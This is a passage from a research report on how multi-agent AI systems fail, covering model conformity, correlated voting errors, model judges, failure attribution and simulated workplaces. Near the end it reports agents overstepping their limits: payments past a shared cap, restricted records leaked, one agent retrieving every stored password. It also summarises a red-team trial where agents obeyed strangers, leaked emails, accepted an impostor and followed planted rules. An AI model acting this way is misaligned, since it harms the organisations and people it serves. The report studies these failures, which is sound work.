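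Models conformed most when they had the least means of checking the answer themselves. Larger models did not resist better than smaller ones. Some of the abandoned answers were probably lucky guesses, so Hussain and Nielbo separately analysed the answers that a model had kept when one other model disagreed. When four other models disagreed, models still abandoned 14.7% of these answers on the knowledge test and 34.4% on the science test. The researchers wrote the other models' answers themselves, so the figures measure how susceptible models are, not how often real teams mislead their members.

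Much of models' conformity may not depend on other agents. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) found that a wrong answer swayed models 91.6% of the time when it appeared only as repeated text, compared with 51.3% when it was attributed to one named speaker. A claim file that repeats a wrong amount could therefore have the same influence as an agent that asserts it. When models abandoned a right answer, they gave the wrong one that replaced it an average probability of 0.92, so an operator could not have spotted the change by looking for low confidence.

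### Blind votes and discussion

The obvious defence against conformity is a blind vote, in which agents answer without seeing one another's work. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared blind voting with discussion, using five copies of GPT-4o and 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions. When the first answers differed, the agents answered again under several conditions, and a majority vote determined the final answer.

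| Method | Accuracy | Tokens relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75.1% | 1.0 |
| Five agents vote blind | 76.2% | 5.0 |
| Five agents reconsider alone, then vote | 77.4% | 6.4 |
| Five agents see one another's answers, then vote | 77.2% | 6.5 |
| Five agents see answers and reasoning, then vote | 77.4% | 10.0 |

Blind voting used five times as much computing as one agent and improved results by about one percentage point. This small gain is consistent with the high correlation between copies of one model. Full discussion did better than the blind vote, but no better than asking each agent to think again alone.

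The comparison also shows that a change of answer is weak evidence of conformity. On questions where the agents disagreed, they changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered without any information about the other agents. Of the answers they kept, they changed 29.3% to another agent's answer once they could see it. Of these 960 changes, 349 were from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Conformity therefore helped slightly more often than it hurt, but a study that shows models only wrong answers cannot detect when it helps.

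Hussain and Nielbo had no such control for instability. But when models abandoned an answer on the knowledge test, they switched to the option the group had named 84% of the time, which instability alone would not explain.

### Dissenters and instructions to resist

Adding a dissenter helps mainly when the dissenter is right. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, one correct voice lowered conformity by 7.5 points on the knowledge test and 16 on factual recall, while a "devil's advocate" who offered a second wrong answer made no reliable difference. Assigning an agent to disagree may therefore not help, because the operator cannot ensure that its answer is correct.

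An agent that sees mostly wrong answers usually ends up wrong, even when one of those answers is correct. Hao and colleagues built groups in which an agent saw four other answers. The agent ended up right 5.6% of the time when none of the four was correct, 14.0% when one was, 61.2% when two were and 89.2% when three were.

Whether a model adopts a wrong answer can also depend on who gives it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested how often 12 open models adopted a wrong answer given unanimously by a group. It labelled the group's members as being on the model's own side or another, based on model family, whether they were human or AI, or an arbitrary colour. The models adopted the wrong answer 13.3% of the time without labels, 16.7% when it came from their own side and 7.6% when it came from another.

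When a model's own group was wrong and a correct dissenter came from outside, conformity rose to 21.4%. A dissenter from within the majority's group made no clear difference. A correct objection from another vendor's model could therefore make a model more likely to go along with its group's wrong answer, although most of these effects disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. Removing the labels that identify which model wrote each answer would avoid the problem more directly.

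Developers can also instruct agents to stand firm, but an agent that ignores wrong advice tends to ignore right advice too. Hussain and Nielbo tested the strongest published method, which asks a model to reflect on its answer. Models kept 7.9 percentage points more of their right answers on the knowledge test, but they accepted 15.3 points fewer correct suggestions after a mistake. Four other instructions had a similar trade-off, including one that the researchers had written to avoid it.

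Working through the problem before answering was the exception, and it helped in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can often derive the answer. In those subjects, models kept right answers 7.2 percentage points more often and accepted correct suggestions 9.6 points more often. It had no clear effect in subjects that depend on recall. Hussain and Nielbo expect looking up a source or running a tool to help more widely, but they did not test this. Their results agree with the experiments on planted errors, in which agents with separate evidence resisted false information better.

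### Panels of model judges

Companies and researchers increasingly use one model to judge another's work. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is marking will mark the wrong answer as right. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company as the judge. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge marks down right answers to questions it would get wrong itself. An insurer that used a model to estimate its agents' error rate could therefore get a figure that is too low, and would need some cases with known answers to correct it.

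A panel of AI judges from different companies can provide far fewer independent votes than it has members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The judges decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

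The panel was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached 94%. On three other question sets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. However, an operator needs known answers to identify the best judge. More complex ways of weighting the votes recovered little of the loss.

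When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these errors may have come from ambiguous sentences that people also disagreed about. But even on sentences where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges provided only as much information as 2.7 independent votes.

Replacing a copy of a model with a different model can make errors considerably less correlated, but choosing that model from another vendor may add little. Begin and colleagues found that the correlation fell from 0.68 between copies of one model to 0.40 between different models, which makes ten agents equivalent to 2.2 independent agents instead of 1.4. Kohli found almost no benefit from diversity, with a correlation of 0.44 between models from one company and 0.39 between models from different companies. The two results are compatible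 because Kohli's panel contained no copies, and even its pairs from one company were different models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. In both studies, a mixed group was equivalent to only about two independent agents.

### A million steps without an error

Voting can still work extremely well, even among copies of one model. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) at the technology company Cognizant used this kind of voting in MAKER, a system they built to solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made every one correctly.

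MAKER gives each move to a fresh agent, which sees only the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move. The agent returns its move and the resulting position. Several agents answer the same step independently, and the system accepts an answer once it is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all wrong votes go to a single alternative, then

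P(step right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ)

If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, a system without voting has practically no chance of completing a million steps without an error. Requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three gives about 99.9%. MAKER used a lead of three with GPT-4.1-mini, a relatively small model.

These calculations assume that separate attempts fail on different steps. To test this, the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps and found none that it got wrong both times. The mistakes were mostly random slips, unlike the shared misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests for. Agents running on the same model can therefore make nearly independent errors on some tasks and highly correlated errors on others.

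The full run still contained some shared errors. More steps started with two wrong votes than would be expected if errors were independent, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. MAKER discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these often came from an agent whose reasoning had gone wrong. This lowered the overall error rate only slightly but removed many of the cases in which two votes were wrong on the same step.

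Like a simple majority vote, MAKER's rule increases errors when a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. *LEAD* (2026) describes this kind of failure in a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. The model repeatedly made the same mistake on steps that were much harder than the others, so extra votes did not improve performance.

The Towers of Hanoi task also differed from most office work because the researchers supplied the strategy, every step was about equally simple, and two answers could be compared exactly. Meyerson and colleagues describe their result as a test of carrying out a plan and leave the harder problem of making the plan largely to future work.

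### The claim of 3.4 errors per million

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to business tasks such as checking invoices and sorting customer complaints. They work for Lyzr, which sells agent software. Their system divides a job into small actions, has five agents perform each one and takes the majority answer. If the vote is close, it brings in as many as eight more agents. The paper reports that agents that are each wrong 5% of the time together make 3.4 errors per million actions, the standard that manufacturers call Six Sigma.

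That figure was calculated, not counted from observed errors. An appendix explains that the error rates come from the binomial formula, which assumes independent errors. For 13 agents the formula gives about one error per million, so 3.4 per million is the target that the design would meet if errors were independent.

The paper also gives a formula for correlated errors:

error rate ≤ (1 − ρ) × (error rate if independent) + ρ × *p*

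Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between different model families. If a single agent's error rate *p* is 5%, or 50,000 errors per million, their formula gives an upper limit of 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.4%, or about 4,000 per million. The limit rises to about 20,000 per million with the correlation of about 0.4 that Kohli and Begin and colleagues found between different models. To guarantee at most 3.4 errors per million with 13 agents, the correlation would have to be below about 0.00005.

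Adding agents after a close vote does not solve this problem, because agents that share an error agree from the start, so the system never adds more. A split vote is still a useful warning. In one of the paper's examples, five agents split three to two over how serious a security report was, which prompted a human review.

For the insurer, the results support voting on narrow tasks with exact answers, such as copying the total from a legible invoice. They support it much less for deciding whether an invoice is forged or what caused a leak when the cause is unclear, because the same misleading detail could influence every agent. The insurer could test which tasks suit voting by running its agents separately on old claims with known answers and counting the cases that more than one gets wrong. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of judges settled after about 200 cases, but those judges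 were wrong about a third of the time. For a task with one error in 1,000, a sample of 200 would probably contain no errors, so the insurer would need thousands of cases to learn whether its agents fail on the same ones.

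## Tests of whether the cause of a failure can be found

Failure attribution means finding the agent and the step that caused a failure. When a wrong result gets past every check, a company has to do this before it can prevent the next one. When researchers introduced the best-known benchmark for failure attribution in 2025, the best of the three methods they tested identified the right step about one time in seven. By autumn 2026, the best methods identified it in about half of short runs and somewhat more than a third of long ones.

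### The decisive error

Most of this research uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When*. Take a failed run and replace one mistaken action with a correct one. Everything before that step stays the same, and everything after it changes to fit. If the run now succeeds, the mistake was decisive. Let *Z* be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, let τ be the original run, and let τ′ be the run after correcting agent *i*'s action at step *t*. Then

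(*i*, *t*) is decisive if *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0

The decisive error, which counts as the cause of the failure, is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into success.

In the invented insurance system, the intake agent recorded A$24,000 for an invoice of A$2,400. If the agent had recorded the correct figure, the insurer would have paid the right sum, so that step is the decisive error. An investigator can find it by comparing the claim file with the invoice.

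The cause is harder to find for the honest claim that went unpaid for weeks, even with a complete log. The log records what happened, but the definition depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the intake agent had written "probably a burst pipe" instead of "unclear", the fraud-check agent might have left the risk score alone, or it might still have raised it because the customer's letter was vague. To find out, the investigator would have to rerun the claim several times with the altered summary, because a language model can respond differently to the same input.

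### 184 failures labelled by hand

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 logs of failed runs by 127 agent teams. 126 of the logs come from teams that a program assembled, each for a single question, and these logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One and have up to 130 steps.

Three experts divided the logs among themselves. For each log, they named the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason, and marked any answer they were unsure of. They discussed the uncertain cases until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. This took 84 hours, or nearly half an hour per log. Sometimes an expert had to visit the same websites as an agent to learn whether a fact was missing or the agent had overlooked it. The experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers. They also did not rerun the systems, so their labels are judgements about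 what a correction would have done.

The researchers then had GPT-4o try to find the errors in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until the first apparent mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the error. In half of the tests it also received the correct answer to the team's question. The table averages the results with and without that answer.

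| Method | Right agent | Right step | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

The often-quoted best results, 53.5% for identifying the agent at fault and 14.2% for identifying the step, come from different methods. Reading the whole log helped the model compare the agents, but the model then chose the step less accurately than chance. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, the three methods almost never found the right step.

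### Results in autumn 2026

A better method can identify the cause of a failure much more accurately with the same model. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trace backwards from the point where the failure becomes visible, following the information each step used. They look for errors that spread along these links and for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. They select up to four candidate steps this way, then use the model to judge whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. Without the search for loops, accuracy on short logs fell from 50.0% to 33.3%.

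Newer models do about as well when simply asked to find the cause of a failure. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the logs to several recent models without any special method.

| Approach | Model | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs | Right agent, short logs | Right agent, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
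| Step by step (2025) | GPT-4o | 15.3% | 8.8% | 26.0% | 32.8% |
| Error tracing | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 74.1% |
| Error tracing | Qwen3.5-397B | 39.7% | 29.3% | 56.4% | 72.4% |
| Error tracing | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 24.6% | 55.6% | 61.4% |
| Direct question | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 67.9% |
| Direct question | Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 78.6% |
| Direct question | Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 82.1% |

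The direct questions covered only part of the benchmark. Judging by the percentages, they covered about 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so the best result on long logs would be 11 out of 28, and its lead over error tracing could be due to chance. The choice of model matters, but a newer model isn't always better. Error tracing worked best with GPT-4o, perhaps because Liao and colleagues had developed their instructions with it.

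A score also needs to be compared with what a simple rule could achieve without reading the log. On the short Who&When logs, always naming the first step is right 15.9% of the time, so a score of 50% reflects real skill. But in three of the five test sets in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, more often than any method the paper tested. The paper studied single agents that handled simulated customer requests and often failed by giving up.

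### Locations encoded but not stated

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether a model that names the wrong step nevertheless encodes the right one. They used seven small open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. As a model reads a log, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers took the activations at the end of each step and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that turns them into a single score:

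score = *w* · *x* + *b*

Here *x* is the list of activations. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that the steps the experts blamed score higher than the rest. The probe's answer for a new log is the step with the highest score.

The researchers asked the largest model, Qwen 7B, in three ways, and it named the right step in at most 14.3% of short logs. The probe found it in 47.6%. Across all seven models, probes were right on 37% to 48% of short logs, compared with 11% to 24% for the best way of asking. On long logs, probes were right on 18% to 29%, compared with 4% to 18%.

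The researchers then tried to make the models use this information. They identified the components whose attention most often fell on the failing step, then fed the step those components selected into the components that shape the answer. On short logs, this raised the accuracy of Qwen 7B's stated answers to 30.2%. This result is stronger evidence than the probe alone because the intervention changed the model's output.

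The probe still had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from labelled examples, which the models did not receive when asked. It may partly have learned which kinds of step experts tend to blame. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found a different shortcut in Who&When Pro, a later benchmark made by inserting errors into successful runs. For two of the benchmark's agent systems, a classifier that read each step in isolation picked the faulty one in 95% to 100% of runs, because it could recognise the inserted text. Who&When contains natural errors, so it lacks that particular clue. The study of the probe also did not cover large models, the best of which already name the right step about as often as the probes on small models do.

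### What better logging can fix

An investigator may be unable to find the cause of a failure because records are missing, because complete records are hard to interpret, or because no single step was decisive. Better logging fixes only the first problem.

Who&When logs contain what the agents wrote but not everything they read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) judges that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of Who&When cases. In the insurance example, a log of outputs would show that the intake agent recorded A$24,000. It would not show whether the agent misread a clear invoice or received a scan with an invisible decimal point, and the two faults need different repairs.

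Chen and colleagues collected 220 failed runs with every input, the agents' instructions and a working copy of each system. To measure how access to this material affects attribution, they gave an attribution agent different amounts of it, along with the correct answer to the task.

| Material available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
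| Complete records, including agents' instructions and system design | 66% | 30% |
| Complete records and the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

Complete records raised the agent's accuracy in finding the labelled step by three quarters, but it still missed that step 70% of the time. Much of the remaining difficulty is in interpreting the records. In Magentic-One, attribution was correct for 52% of errors in the last third of a run but 8% of those in the first third. When an orchestrator divides a task badly, the damage may not be visible until many steps later, after several plausible actions. More logging gives the investigator more to read, and it cannot supply reasoning that a model never wrote down in readable form.

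Long runs by single agents are hard to interpret too. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, tested how well six leading models could find an agent's first mistake. The best result was 63% on scientific tasks, which averaged ten steps, and 27% on software tasks, which averaged 28 steps. A small model trained for the purpose did better than the leading ones, so mistakes may become easier to find as methods improve.

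Rerunning may help more than the small gain from 30% to 33% suggests, because the attribution agent mostly replayed single steps. An engineer could instead run a failed claim 20 times unchanged and 20 times with one step corrected. If 3 of the unchanged runs succeed and 18 of the corrected ones do, the step clearly matters, however an expert would have labelled it. Engineers can also change the code, question the customer and look up the facts. None of these benchmarks measured how often engineers with such access find the cause.

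### Several decisive errors, or none

The definition gives a clear answer when one mistake ruins an otherwise sound run. In the decimal-point case, however, at least two later corrections would also have prevented the overpayment. The assessment agent could have compared the amount with the invoice, and so could the payment agent. Choosing the earliest is a convention, and other researchers have chosen differently:

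- Zhang and colleagues would blame the intake agent, whose correction comes first.
- Chen and colleagues look for the point at which failure became inevitable, and they count a missed check if an agent had the job of checking. If the assessment agent was supposed to verify the amount, they would blame it.
- Naagarajan and Streif look for the first action after which the goal is out of reach, which here is the payment.

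All three answers are consistent with the same complete log. Wang and colleagues, who reread failed runs to see where errors began, also treat finding an error's origin and finding the decisive step as separate questions.

Experts disagree about which steps caused a failure even when they follow the same instructions. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three specialists independently marked every step that contributed to failure in 289 logs. They differed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they disagreed about what makes a good strategy. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept an attempt to write code. The researchers found that models asked several times gave attributions close to the experts' varied answers, and they argue that benchmarks with one right answer underrate models. Their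 argument is partly persuasive, although several guesses are also more likely than one to include a match. A ranked list of steps would still be more useful to an engineer than a single label that hides the disagreement.

Some failures have no decisive error. Suppose the vague letter and a recent change of bank account would each have raised the unpaid claim's risk score on its own. The claim would then be paid on time only if the summary were corrected and the question about the account were also resolved. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases by choosing the correction that reduces the failure most, but this replaces a yes-or-no test with one of degree.

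Failures often appear to have diffuse causes, at least in long tasks. Rahman and colleagues found that about 43% of failed runs had no turning point and that the failure built up gradually. The study covered single agents, and its annotators may have missed a mistake in some of these runs. Naagarajan and Streif used a stricter mechanical test, replaying the correct actions to see when they stopped working. Only 66 of 596 failures in their main set had a step that put the goal out of reach. In most of the others, the agent stopped while success was still possible, which is a failure to act and need not be diffuse. The share ranged from 0% to 87.4% across models and tasks, so a figure from one system is weak evidence about another.

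Inserting known errors into runs avoids disputes over which step to label as the cause of a failure. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 runs in which a single inserted error turned success into failure. The set excludes failures with no decisive error, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of its runs still have several acceptable answers. Even when the cause is known to the testers, the step can still be hard for a model to find. In *VERSE* (2026), which inserted faults into 1,354 runs of its own, a model named the exact step 36.9% of the time and came within one step 57.3% of the time.

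Looking for a single decisive error is reasonable when a failure comes from a slip such as a misplaced decimal point. For other failures, it would be more informative to estimate how much each possible correction, or combination of corrections, raises the chance of success.

### Repair, audit and liability

Engineers can repair a system without settling which error was the real cause, provided they find a change that prevents the failure from recurring. The best place for that change may be well after the decisive error. For example, having the payment agent read the invoice total would stop the misplaced decimal point and other wrong amounts. An approximate location can be enough to start a repair, and reading each long Who&When log all at once came within five steps of the labelled error 43% of the time. Attribution is also more reliable across many failures than for a single one. All three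 methods that Zhang and colleagues tested correctly identified which Magentic-One agent made decisive errors most often.

An audit requires more, because the auditor has to justify a conclusion about a particular case. A model that names the right step half the time can help the auditor decide where to start reading, but its answer is not evidence of what happened. The insurer can help by keeping each agent's inputs, outputs and instructions, and a record of the system version. It should also keep any automated alerts. Naagarajan and Streif point out that someone could use a failure detector to quietly discard bad runs, and recommend making the alerts part of the audit trail. People need to review those alerts, because if 5% of runs failed, only a quarter of the alerts at the detector's usual setting would correspond to real failures.

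The definition of a decisive error resembles the "but for" test that many courts use in liability cases, under which an act caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Courts also consider who had a duty to prevent the harm, so identifying the agent that erred does not settle who should pay. If an insurer runs every agent in its claims process, the customer's complaint is against the insurer whichever agent erred. The agent's identity matters more when several companies supply or operate the agents, but each company may then hold only part of the record.

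Searching for the faulty agent is especially unhelpful when a failure's cause is spread across several agents. The customer whose claim sat unpaid for weeks suffered a loss even though each agent acted reasonably. It would be more useful to ask whether the insurer had limited how long a claim could wait, and whether anyone was responsible for noticing when a claim exceeded that limit.

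## Workplace trials, production use and reported incidents

Most companies that use AI agents don't yet connect them into teams where one agent's error could spread widely, so evidence about connected agents at work comes mostly from simulated companies, laboratory trials and a few public experiments. The best-known incidents of 2025 and 2026 mostly involve failures that a single agent could produce.

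### What companies have deployed

In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that sell agents. They found two common uses. Some agents help staff with coding, research or scheduling, where a person can review the output or a program can test it. Others do narrow, high-volume work that involves customers, such as extracting information from submitted documents or answering questions from a handbook. Companies often had several agents but rarely designed them to work together, except in coding tools.

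Some of the narrow systems pass work through stages. A router agent may send a query to a specialist agent, but usually only one agent is active at a time, and the specialist receives the whole original request, so there is little room for the misunderstandings that summaries can cause. Allianz uses a longer chain, with seven agents for spoiled-food claims. Agents can also affect one another without anyone planning it, such as when two employees' assistants edit the same document, calendar or codebase, and a company that counted only the agent teams it designed would miss these interactions.

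The consultation was small, with ten people credited, and it produced no percentages. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives figures from interviews with 20 development teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Of the practitioners surveyed, 86 had a system in production or in a pilot.

Most of these systems gave agents little freedom. In 68% of them, an agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One system that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and then identifies risks. The agent works out how to do each task but cannot change the sequence of tasks.

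About 93% of the systems served people, and the rest served other software. This figure covers only final users, so it leaves out agents that pass work to one another inside a system. Of the 22 systems whose developers answered the question about model use, 59% used more than one model. This does not show that those systems had more than one agent, because a single agent can use a cheap model for simple subtasks and a stronger one for hard ones.

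People checked the output in 74% of the systems, a language model did so in 52%, and many systems used both. Only 31 developers answered this question. Short runs and human checks limit how far an error can spread before someone can notice it, but the reviewer may have no quick way to tell that the output is wrong. The team working on insurance approvals reported that some mistakes become apparent only later, as financial losses or delays for patients.

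Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own professional networks, and companies chose whether to take part. The main analysis covers only systems that had reached a pilot or production. If a company abandoned a team of agents for failing too often, that team would not appear in the figures.

Agent use has since grown, at least in large companies. In a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 40% of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. These figures cover agents of every kind, so they don't show how many work in teams.

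Companies seem less sure about letting AI agents change live systems without human approval. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, describes a VentureBeat survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56% of respondents said their organisation let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated checks alone, or was preparing to do so within a year, down from 75% in July. The fall may partly reflect a different set of respondents, and the question combines current practice with plans.

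### Large teams in research

Agent teams have produced their strongest results in research, where the work divides easily or a computer can check the answer. In June 2025, Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent sends out several subagents to search in parallel. On the company's internal test, the system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent running on the same model as the lead agent.

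The team also used far more computing. Anthropic estimates that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and that a team uses about 15 times as many as a chat. On a separate test of web research, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Part of the gain therefore probably came from using more tokens, and a company might get that part by giving a single agent a larger token budget. This helps explain why the result differs from the experiments by Kim and colleagues, where teams and single agents had equal budgets and the average gain from teamwork was close to zero. Parallel subagents still have a practical advantage, because together they can read more than fits in one agent's context window.

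OpenAI used a much larger team, about 10,000 agents, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents found a solution in 88 hours, and OpenAI published it in September 2026. Credit for the method is disputed, but a computer checked the proof, so its correctness does not depend on agents agreeing with one another.

By the odds formula for checkers, a check is more useful the fewer wrong results it accepts, and a proof checker accepts practically none. Thousands of agents can therefore produce mostly wrong attempts, and share many of the same mistakes, without a wrong proof getting through. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians meant. An insurer has no comparable checker for forged invoices, so success in mathematics is weak evidence that a large team of agents would handle claims reliably.

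### Permitted payments that break a shared limit

Because companies seldom publish their agents' records, some researchers have simulated companies. The *Enterprise Agent Interaction Risk Inspection Suite* (EAIR; Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents that each stay within their own rules can still break a rule of the whole organisation. Its developers, most of whom work at Microsoft or LMU Munich, built five small simulated workplaces and tested ten models from seven vendors in each. The 1,158 runs include 138 for side experiments.

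In the first workplace, a customer deals with five service agents in turn: support, retention, billing, service recovery and escalation. Each agent can pay compensation up to its own limit, and a finance agent reviews larger requests. The company also limits the total for one customer to $40 a quarter. If three agents each made a permitted payment of $15 in the same quarter, for example, the total would exceed that limit by $5. Every agent can read the compensation policy and look up earlier payments. Another model plays an opportunistic customer.

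The payments exceeded the shared cap in 47 of 60 runs. Five of the ten models exceeded it in all six of their runs, and the models that did so least often exceeded it in two of six. When the researchers increased the pressure to perform, the agents made larger payments and checked the payment history less often. The agents had access to the information they needed to stay within the cap, but the software let them make payments without checking it.

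The other four workplaces test different rules. The table gives the main failure in each.

| Simulated work | Failure | Runs with the failure | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service agents compensate a customer | Payments exceed the shared cap | 47 of 60 (78%) | 33–100% |
| An agent asks a specialist agent for records on someone's behalf | Restricted information reaches that person | 70 of 90 (78%) | 11–100% |
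| Agents choose a reviewer for a contract | The contract bypasses the reviewer who has the relevant policy | 149 of 240 (62%) | 17–92% |
| Notes about a discount pass through several records | The customer receives a wrong account of the discount's approval status | 38 of 150 (25%) | 7–60% |
| A vice-president wrongly blames a vendor for an incident | The official report also blames the vendor | 24 of 120 (20%) | 0–67% |

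The leaked records are a case of the confused deputy, as was the insurer's payment agent trusting an internal request for an emergency advance. The specialist agent could have asked what the person was allowed to see, but it did not in any of the 90 runs. When it disclosed something restricted, the requesting agent passed it on 70 of 73 times. In the simulated personnel department, agents never revealed anyone's pay but revealed performance ratings in 21 of 30 runs. The models seem to treat some information as confidential without being told to, but this is a poor substitute for checking permissions.

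The discount failures show how a statement can change as agents pass it on. In one run, a finance manager said in a meeting that they personally favoured an 18% discount, although the pricing committee had not approved it. A later summary did not mention that approval was missing, the customer database recorded the request as reviewed, and the final email presented the discount as approved. Later steps caught many such errors. Wrong information appeared during a handoff in 96 runs, but in 60 of them it never reached the customer.

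In the incident reports, who made a claim affected how agents checked it. When an intern wrongly blamed the vendor, the official report repeated the accusation in 1.7% of runs, compared with 20% when a vice-president with power over the reviewer made the same claim. Reviewers also opened fewer evidence records when the vice-president made the claim. A further 48-run test suggested that power over the reviewer mattered more than the title, but the difference could be due to chance.

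No model was safest across all five workplaces. Llama 3.3 70B leaked restricted information in only one of nine runs, but it sent the contract to the wrong reviewer in 21 of 24. Changing vendors would therefore not reliably fix these problems.

The percentages do not estimate how often real companies have these problems, because Ma and colleagues chose situations in which the failures could occur. A company whose customers rarely ask for compensation twice, for example, would seldom reach its cap. Each model also had only 6 to 24 runs per workplace. The experiment is better evidence of how the failures happen, because four of the five main ones occurred with every model tested.

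### Repairing the workflow

Ma and colleagues also tested whether agents could find and repair these failures. An auditing agent reads the record of a run and the company's policies and permissions, without being told which failure to look for. It has to name the broken rule, trace how the failure developed and cite the steps that prove it. A second agent then changes the workflow, a third reviews the change, and the researchers run the new version.

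In 100 recorded runs, the auditing agent found the target failure in all 44 that contained it. It also reported a problem in 33 of the other 56, though some of those findings may have been genuine failures of another kind. With the same instructions, Grok 4.20 Reasoning found the target failure in only 18 of the 44. The strict reporting format made the findings easier to check. Every citation led to a real step in the record in 80 of 81 findings, compared with 42 of 87 when the same model wrote a free-text report.

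The repairs build the missing rule into the software. To prevent another leak of records, each request now carries the permissions of the person making it, so the specialist agent no longer has to ask about them. Incident reports go through an independent check of the evidence before they become official. For payments, Ma and colleagues recommend a running total that covers all the agents.

In 100 new runs, 20 for each workplace, the original failures occurred three times, all in the emails about discounts. The agents still answered all 20 requests for records and completed all 20 incident reports. All the runs used a single model set-up, and no failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The auditing agent also reported other problems in 30 of the repaired runs. A company can apparently fix a failure of this kind once someone has identified the rule, but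 the fix does little to stop agents from breaking rules that nobody has specified.

The auditing agent found similar failures in records from outside the simulation. In one trace from the Berkeley collection, an agent needed an access token for a single service, but another agent with wider access looked up the stored passwords for every account instead. The passwords for nine services stayed in the shared record after the agents had obtained the right token.

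### Two weeks in a live laboratory

The simulated workplaces had fixed tasks and rules. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a more open trial, in which six agents had their own email accounts, file storage and extensive control over their own cloud computers, and were connected to group chats. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make them misbehave. The paper reports eleven cases, which the table groups by outcome.

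| Outcome | Cases | Did it need a second agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents obeyed strangers or disclosed private information, including 124 email records | 2 | No |
| Agents disabled or overloaded their owner's services, or stopped responding to other users | 3 | No |
| An agent accepted an impostor as its owner | 1 | No |
| The model provider's service cut off answers on politically sensitive subjects | 1 | No |
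| An agent emailed a false accusation to its contacts | 1 | No, although other agents were part of the intended audience |
| An agent followed harmful rules that an outsider had planted | 1 | Only for the rules to spread |
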